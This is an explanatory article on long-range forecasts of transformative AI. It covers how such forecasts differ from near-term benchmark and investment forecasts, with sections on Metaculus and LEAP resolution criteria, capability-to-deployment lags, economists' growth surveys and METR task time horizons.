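# Long-range forecasts of transformative AI and how they differ from near-term capability and investment forecasts

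## What a forecast about AI says: target, date and probability

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, companies and governments try to predict when it will arrive by surveying experts, pooling the guesses of online crowds and building mathematical models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found that, over about five years, expert forecasts shifted from the middle of the century toward the near term. Their review covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

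People often use "AI forecast" for these dates, for predictions of what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two, and for predictions of how much companies will spend on AI and earn from it. The three kinds of forecast rest on different evidence and go wrong in different ways. A forecast unrelated to AI helps show why.

### The parts of a forecast

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, estimated how full Italy's natural gas stores would be on May 15, 2026, as reported by a public database of European gas storage. Their combined estimate was 54.7%, with about a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 53% and 56%. The actual figure was 54.26%.

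The forecast target is the event or quantity being predicted, here the percentage of storage in use. The forecast range is the time from the day of the prediction to May 15. The forecast gives a 50% probability that the percentage will be between 53% and 56%. The resolution criteria are the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Here the rule is to look up the percentage of storage in use on May 15.

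AI questions are rarely so tidy, and the trouble usually lies in the resolution criteria. Metaculus users forecast AGI under two different sets. The easier set comes from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In the original wording, a single system has to:

- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person;
- score 90% or more on a test of common-sense reading;
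- match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

If people dispute a case, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The harder set includes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges deliberately challenge the machine, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold.

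Around the middle of 2026, Metaculus users gave the easier version a median date of September 2027 and the harder version November 2030. A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. A newspaper could truthfully report either date as when forecasters expect AGI.

Some forecasts are settled by a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for an outstanding record on short-range questions. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks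 in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, but the panel's opinion still settles the question.

A vote is a workable way to resolve a forecast of a vague event, but such forecasts are easy to misreport. Under *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter complained that the institute had published answers about several AI scenarios without explaining that the question was which scenario would come closest to reality. The institute promised a correction. The commenter also suspected a deeper problem, because panelists had to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario. Expecting 30% of a panel to pick a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 30% chance.

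### Reading a distribution over dates

Forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty spread their probability over many years. The philosopher Toby Ord did this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, and compared his own distribution with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's target is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Ord's is transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

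| Chance that the event has happened | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | about 2029 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% | after 2050 | about 2126 |

Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but his single most likely year is 2028, and he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail stretching decades into the future, while none of its probability can fall in the past. The most likely period also depends on how the calendar is divided. If the same distribution is grouped by US presidential term, the next term is the most likely, at 35%, compared with 28% for the current one.

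Saying that something "could happen by" a date conveys little without a probability. Kokotajlo can fairly say that such AI could arrive by 2027, since he gives that a 10% chance, but so can someone who gives it 1% or 45%. A careless reader could take Kokotajlo's distribution as a forecast of 2027, 2028 or 2030.

Several newspapers have already done this with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In a note added to the scenario, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that 2027 had been their likeliest year and that their medians were somewhat later. When they published new estimates, the newspapers compared the old likeliest year with the new medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end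 of 2030, so measuring from 2027 adds about a year to the delay. The medians then moved about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so the 2030 in the table is out of date.

A forecast date can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will vote before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. That date is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, half of the 80%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, or 60% overall, so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people. Kokotajlo and his coauthors use a different condition. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines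 Update* (2026), their dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Anyone who thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates than theirs, even if they agree with every technical judgment.

### Three kinds of forecast

Ord's even odds on transformative AI by 2038 are a long-range forecast. An example of a near-term capability forecast is Metaculus users' estimate that the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles, will be 96.5. Investment and revenue forecasts predict amounts of money. In 2023, for example, the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single large model within a year. The scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) shows that the report graded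 this prediction as a miss a year later.

| | Long-range forecast of transformative AI | Near-term capability forecast | Investment or revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forecast | A broad change in society, or AI able to do most human work | A score or measurement on a named test | Dollars spent or earned |
| How far ahead | A year or two to a century | Months to about two years | A quarter to several years |
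| How soon the forecaster learns the result | When the event arrives, if people agree that it has | Often within weeks, at most a year or two | When companies report their accounts |
| What the forecast is for | Deciding what to prepare for | Planning products and safety tests, spotting surprises | Budgeting, lending, valuing companies |

The third row matters most, as the LEAP survey of April and May 2026 shows. Besides the date for AGI, panelists forecast a result on a test run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview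 of Anthropic's model Mythos, so most of the increase expected for the rest of the year had happened before the survey closed. It may take decades to find out whether the panel's AGI forecast was right.

Fast feedback of this kind, which isn't available for forecasts about 2050, makes people change their minds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher described making forecasts for the end of 2026 that felt much too conservative a month later.

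Near-term results help in assessing long-range forecasts but can't settle them, because people who agree about a benchmark can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how good a proxy they think benchmarks are for progress toward human-level AI.

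Near-term and long-range forecasts also serve different purposes. A company ordering chips needs a spending figure that is roughly right. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat forecasts as defense planners treat scenarios, preparing for those that are plausible and serious without waiting for agreement on the odds. A forecast that is far too vague to score can still be useful for this kind of planning.

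### A hard case: AGI by the end of 2027

Distance in time used to be enough to separate long-range forecasts of transformative AI from near-term capability and investment forecasts, but it no longer is. In October 2026 the State of AI Report published nine predictions for the following twelve months. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. The last is, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026) pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that this prediction comes with no definition of AGI, whereas other forecasting groups write down their definitions first.

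This forecast is near-term and will be graded in 2027. The answer depends almost entirely on the grader's definition of AGI, so graders could agree on every fact and still reach different answers. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that AGI already exists, on a definition that requires software to learn new skills, collaborate and build tools. On Metaculus in mid-2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was a little over half on the easier criteria and under a quarter on the harder ones. LEAP's experts put about 20% on AGI by 2039, after allowing for their 80% condition.

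A careful forecaster can supply some of the details that a vague forecast leaves out. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Late that year Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast checkable. The post took powerful AI to mean systems that can automate nearly all AI research, remote scientific research at a typical company or lab, and remote white-collar jobs. It counted the prediction as failed if AI systems clearly cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so the post assumed that "we expect" meant about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%.

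This is an improvement, but the tasks, the deadline and the probability are all Redwood's own reading, and Anthropic could reject any of them. Another way to make a forecast checkable is to forecast an announcement. In late 2025, The Information reported that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. Anyone can check whether a company has made an announcement, but this leaves the original problem of checking whether the claim is true.

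Redwood also worked backward from Anthropic's date to results that should appear before then, which is probably the best way to handle such a claim. The early signs were mixed. Redwood had extrapolated the existing trend to a three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and METR recorded that horizon in May. But in Redwood's scenario where Anthropic is right, research engineers work almost three times as fast by June, and Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding speedup in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was about twofold.

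"AGI by the end of 2027" belongs with the long-range claims despite its near date, because its target is unclear and nobody making such claims has a record of getting them right. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who answered the AI Futures Project's survey about 2025 learned within a year that they had been about right on benchmarks and had underestimated revenue growth. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, and they have learned nothing definite about whether that date is right.

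Forecasters usually measure a record with a scoring rule, and the best known is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a superforecaster median of 0.111 on two rounds of ForecastBench, a standing set of forecasting questions.

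If July 2027 comes without powerful AI, a 50% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25 and Redwood's 6% will have 0.0036. That would be some evidence for Redwood's judgment, though not much, because half the events that a good forecaster puts at 50% should not happen. Testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes dozens of resolved questions. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but it attached no probabilities to them, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. AGI forecasters often give probabilities, but Sarma and colleagues found that they lack resolved forecasts to check them against.

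## Capability, deployment and economic change as separate targets

Forecasters who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive are often predicting different events. Some mean the first machine that can do a certain kind of work, while others mean the economic change such machines might cause, which could come years or decades later.

### Transformative AI, AGI, HLMI and FAOL

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term transformative AI for AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was helping the grantmaker Open Philanthropy choose which causes to fund, and he wanted a term for the size of AI's effects, whether or not the machines resembled human minds. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one. On that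 version, AI is transformative if at least one of these is true:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main cause of such a transition.

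Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would probably meet the rough one too, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. Open Philanthropy later stressed that by "transformative AI" it meant a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the term "transformative AI" was catching on among scholars and contrasts it with older terms that focus on human-like or very general systems. On Karnofsky's definition, AI that only sped up science could count as transformative even if it couldn't do most jobs.

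AGI is one of the older terms. Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's definition at the time, a machine that could "successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues adopt something close to this. They also describe a psychological test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which divides human cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A forecast of AGI on that test would be almost as easy to check as a benchmark forecast. Under OpenAI's definition, someone has to decide which tasks count and how many make up "most".

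High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has two different definitions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2014 survey of experts, defined it as machine intelligence that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a much more demanding definition. In its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine as good as the typical accountant, driver and nurse could meet the older definition and fall well short of the newer one. Sarma and colleagues attach the older wording to the 2023 survey's results, which makes the researchers seem to have forecast a less capable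 technology than they did.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from the same AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions for both HLMI and FAOL include the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents also misread the question as being about adoption, which might help explain why researchers put FAOL so much later than HLMI. In the December 2024 survey, they put FAOL at 2098 and HLMI at 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

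### Three stages

Sarma and colleagues divide the progression from a new AI capability to a changed society into three stages. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use the capability widely in products and at work. Societal transformation begins when AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

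The definitions above belong almost entirely to the first stage:

| Term | What has to be true | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, rough definition (Karnofsky) | AI has set off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Transformation |
| Transformative AI, jobs condition (Karnofsky) | AI can do the tasks that make up most jobs, at about the cost of employing people | Capability |
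| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | AI can do most economically valuable work at human level or better | Capability |
| HLMI, older definition (Müller and Bostrom) | AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | Capability |
| HLMI, newer definition (Grace and colleagues) | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Capability |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Capability |

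"Transformative AI" can refer to what AI is able to do or to the change it has caused. Toby Ord's definition mixes the two by including both AI that could take over the world and AI that has doubled the rate of scientific progress.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". If a company builds AGI in 2030 and businesses take two to four decades to profit from it, as American manufacturers did with electricity, large effects on jobs would appear between 2050 and 2070. Both forecasts would then be right. They conflict only if the lag is shorter than 15 years.

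### Adding a lag to a capability date

In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* coauthor Scott Alexander forecasts capability and deployment separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates the lag between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs. If the lag is a fixed number of years, each deployment date is that many years after the corresponding AGI date.

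| | AGI exists | AI does half of knowledge work, 2-year lag | 10-year lag | 30-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 | 2057 |
| 50% chance by | 2034 | 2036 | 2044 | 2064 |
| 75% chance by | 2045 | 2047 | 2055 | 2075 |
| Chance by 2045 | 75% | about 70% | about 52% | 0% |

The last row assumes that the probability rises evenly between Alexander's dates. Someone who accepts all of those dates for AGI but expects a 30-year lag would see no chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2045, because AGI would have had to exist by 2015.

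Nobody knows the lag, so a forecaster should spread probability over it. Someone who thinks lags of 2, 10 and 30 years are equally likely should average the chances of the change by 2045 under each, which gives about 41%. The median date is therefore later than 2045, even though adding the middle lag of 10 years to Alexander's median of 2034 gives 2044. The medians don't add up because, compared with a 10-year lag, a 30-year lag delays the change by 20 years, while a 2-year lag brings it forward by only 8.

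Alexander gives a 25% chance that the lag is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he shortens that figure for AI because it has spread faster so far.

### The argument for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the economic effects of AI will take decades to arrive. Their case for a long lag rests on four premises:

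1. AI affects the economy when people use it, and its mere existence changes little.
2. To use it well, companies have to change other things, such as how they organize work, what they train people to do and who is responsible for mistakes.
3. People and institutions make these changes slowly, however good the technology is.
4. AI is like earlier general-purpose technologies in needing such changes.

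Hardly anyone disputes that AI has to be used to matter economically. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) says that adoption is often slower than people in the technology industry predict.

Factory electrification is the standard evidence that useful technology requires other changes and that those changes are slow. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work. This often required a new building, which managers had to learn to run.

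The dispute is over whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity, which required people to redesign factories around electric motors. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. Companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. More importantly, sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Alexander argues that a company adopting computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and may not want to hire the people, whereas AGI could do all of that work itself, starting the day after the company signs a contract. It could also plan the training of the human staff.

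This reply is strong, but it applies only to AI that is already good enough to do the integration. It also does little to answer concerns about regulation. Alexander considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer lag, and it accounts for almost all of his probability that the lag will exceed ten years. As a counterexample, he cites the robotaxi company Waymo, which regulation delayed by only about five years. ChatGPT's 100 million users are weaker evidence than they seem, since a person can try a chatbot without their employer changing how it operates.

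### Fast progress and modest effects so far

AI companies are adopting AI fastest. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), and OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. Adoption is easier at these companies because their work is mostly software, their staff know the tools well, and no outside regulator has to approve how they write code. Their experience shows that the lag between capability and deployment can be very short under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or construction firms.

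Over the same period, AI's effects have been hard to find in statistics for the whole economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research in March 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. Growth figures are also ambiguous, because spending on data centers adds to output during construction, before anyone has used them to work better.

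The commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who predicted AI would improve very quickly have been right, but the economic growth and job losses that others expected to follow have yet to show up.

The slow-diffusion argument predicts modest effects so far. These effects aren't much evidence against fast diffusion after AGI, though, because Alexander's argument depends on AI that can do nearly all knowledge work, which he doesn't think exists yet. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns how fast companies adopt AI that still needs a lot of human help.

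### What economists expect

Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his colleagues also ran a study that separates beliefs about AI's capabilities from beliefs about the economic effects of those capabilities. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it, so they weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people they had invited.

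Participants first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050 given everything they believed. They then made the same forecasts assuming each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, and said how likely each scenario was:

- With slow progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
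- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The instructions warned that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. On average, economists assigned a probability of 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one.

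Despite expecting significant progress, economists forecast an economy much like today's. Their median forecast for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, was 2.5% for the years up to 2030, barely above the recent 2.4%. Assuming rapid progress, it rose to 3.3%. They expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61% in 2030, or to about 59% with rapid progress. The groups differ more in their forecasts for 2050, where growth is the annual average over the preceding five years:

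| | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, assuming rapid progress | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, assuming rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If economists are right about the rapid scenario, its extra point of growth will make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. Labor force participation would fall by 7 points from its early 2026 level of 62%, but it would also fall by 2.8 points in the slow scenario, largely because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, about 10 million workers, to AI.

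No group's median forecast amounts to transformative AI. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, but forecasters often take a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's. The medians are far below that, even for a world in which AI does most things better than people. The economists' deployment forecasts show why, since they estimated that generative AI assisted with about 3% of work hours in 2024 and, assuming rapid progress, expected 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

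In their written explanations, economists most often cited the lag between a technology's arrival and its effects, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some pointed to physical limits, because power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. A few doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

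The survey may understate how much people expect from AI because it displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to those figures. In February 2026, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

### How much disagreement survives rapid progress

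Economists disagree more about economic growth when they all assume rapid AI progress than they do without that assumption. The middle half of their best guesses for growth up to 2030 runs from 2.0% to 3.0% without the assumption and from 2.9% to 4.5% with it. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. If that were so, economists who all assume rapid progress would largely agree about growth.

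Karger and colleagues measured this more formally by pooling the economists' probability distributions and asking where the variance, a measure of spread, comes from. They used a standard identity. If Y is growth and S is the AI scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread caused by differences between scenarios. They then split each term into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them. For growth up to 2030 the shares were:

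| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how AI would affect growth is therefore about fifty times as large as disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Uncertainty within each economist's own forecast is larger than either disagreement, and it increases with faster AI progress. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast rises from 1.49 points overall to 1.98 points in the rapid scenario.

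The 0.3% is small partly because economists expect AI to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability below about 7%, and a quarter give it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, the same gap changes expected growth by more than 3.5 points. Disagreement about capabilities therefore has a large effect on growth forecasts among people who already believe that capable AI would transform the economy.

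The scenarios are also broad, so two economists could both assume rapid progress but imagine different AI capabilities. The method would then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, since most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The problem is probably worse for the 2050 forecasts because the scenarios stop at 2030, so the method also counts any disagreement about AI's progress over the following twenty years as disagreement about its effects.

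Outside economics, Cunningham's view may be closer to the truth. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff with the American public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to agree roughly on what capable AI would do to jobs and to disagree mainly about how soon it will exist.

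## Near-term capability forecasts

People who disagree about when capable AI will arrive can still compare their predictions for the next few months. A near-term capability forecast starts with a measure, such as a test score. The forecaster fits a line or curve to past results, extends it to a chosen date, and compares the prediction with the actual result, usually within a year. This method, called trend extrapolation, assumes that the quantity will keep changing at its past rate.

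*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how Ajeya Cotra of METR went through these steps early in 2026. The best model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. This task length had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was already 12 hours.

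### Choosing a measure that lasts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a test can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of the range. Bad and terrible models both score 0%, and good and excellent models both score 100%. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models score near the top, and Sarma and colleagues found that this often happens within two years of a test's release.

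Saturation limits how far a benchmark trend can be extrapolated. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that stump many graduate students. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 scored 49% on it, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 87%. That is a rise of about 3.4 points a month. A straight line through the two results reaches 100%, the maximum possible score, in early November 2025 and exceeds it after that.

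One solution is to combine many tests using a statistical method that Ho and colleagues developed, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models that took both an easier and a harder test link the two, so the index can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The drawback is that a five-point rise on the index has no obvious equivalent in the work a model can do.

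METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how this let METR put three very different sets of tasks on one scale. The easiest set includes steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest consists of research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours. An hour of human work means the same thing in 2019 and 2026, and the scale has no maximum score.

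### How METR measures a task time horizon

METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours. Like new employees, they know little about the task beforehand, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

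METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks for runs in which the model cheated. This gives a set of successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, to which METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

METR chooses h and β to fit the curve to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β controls how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t / h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

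A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80%. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, which may be why others give 12 hours for the first figure.) Todd's numbers imply a β of about 0.53. A curve with that slope gives the model about a two-thirds chance of completing a four-hour task, and a 95% chance only for tasks of about three minutes. The three-minute figure is an extrapolation from the curve. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because measuring 99% accurately would take many more tasks. Still, the figure supports the objection of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the main problem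 with these systems is reliability.

The 50% horizon is an average across tasks, though people often misread it as a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

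### Doubling times

METR reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. Then in January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models:

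| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, the new tasks alone make progress look much faster. On the expanded test, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper. The uncertainty ranges overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 for the new.

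One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) provides a rough check on these numbers. It counts eight doublings between GPT-4's horizon of four minutes and the best model's horizon of 17 hours in April 2026. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 37 months earlier, so the horizon doubled about every 4.6 months.

### How the forecasts spread apart

A forecaster who knows the present horizon H and the doubling time d can calculate the horizon after m months as H × 2^(m/d). The table below starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR recorded for the Mythos preview in May 2026. METR fitted its doubling times to the 50% horizon but finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

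| Doubling time | January 2027, 8 months later | January 2029, 32 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 74 hours |
| 4 months | 12 hours | 800 hours |
| 89 days | 21 hours | about 6,000 hours |

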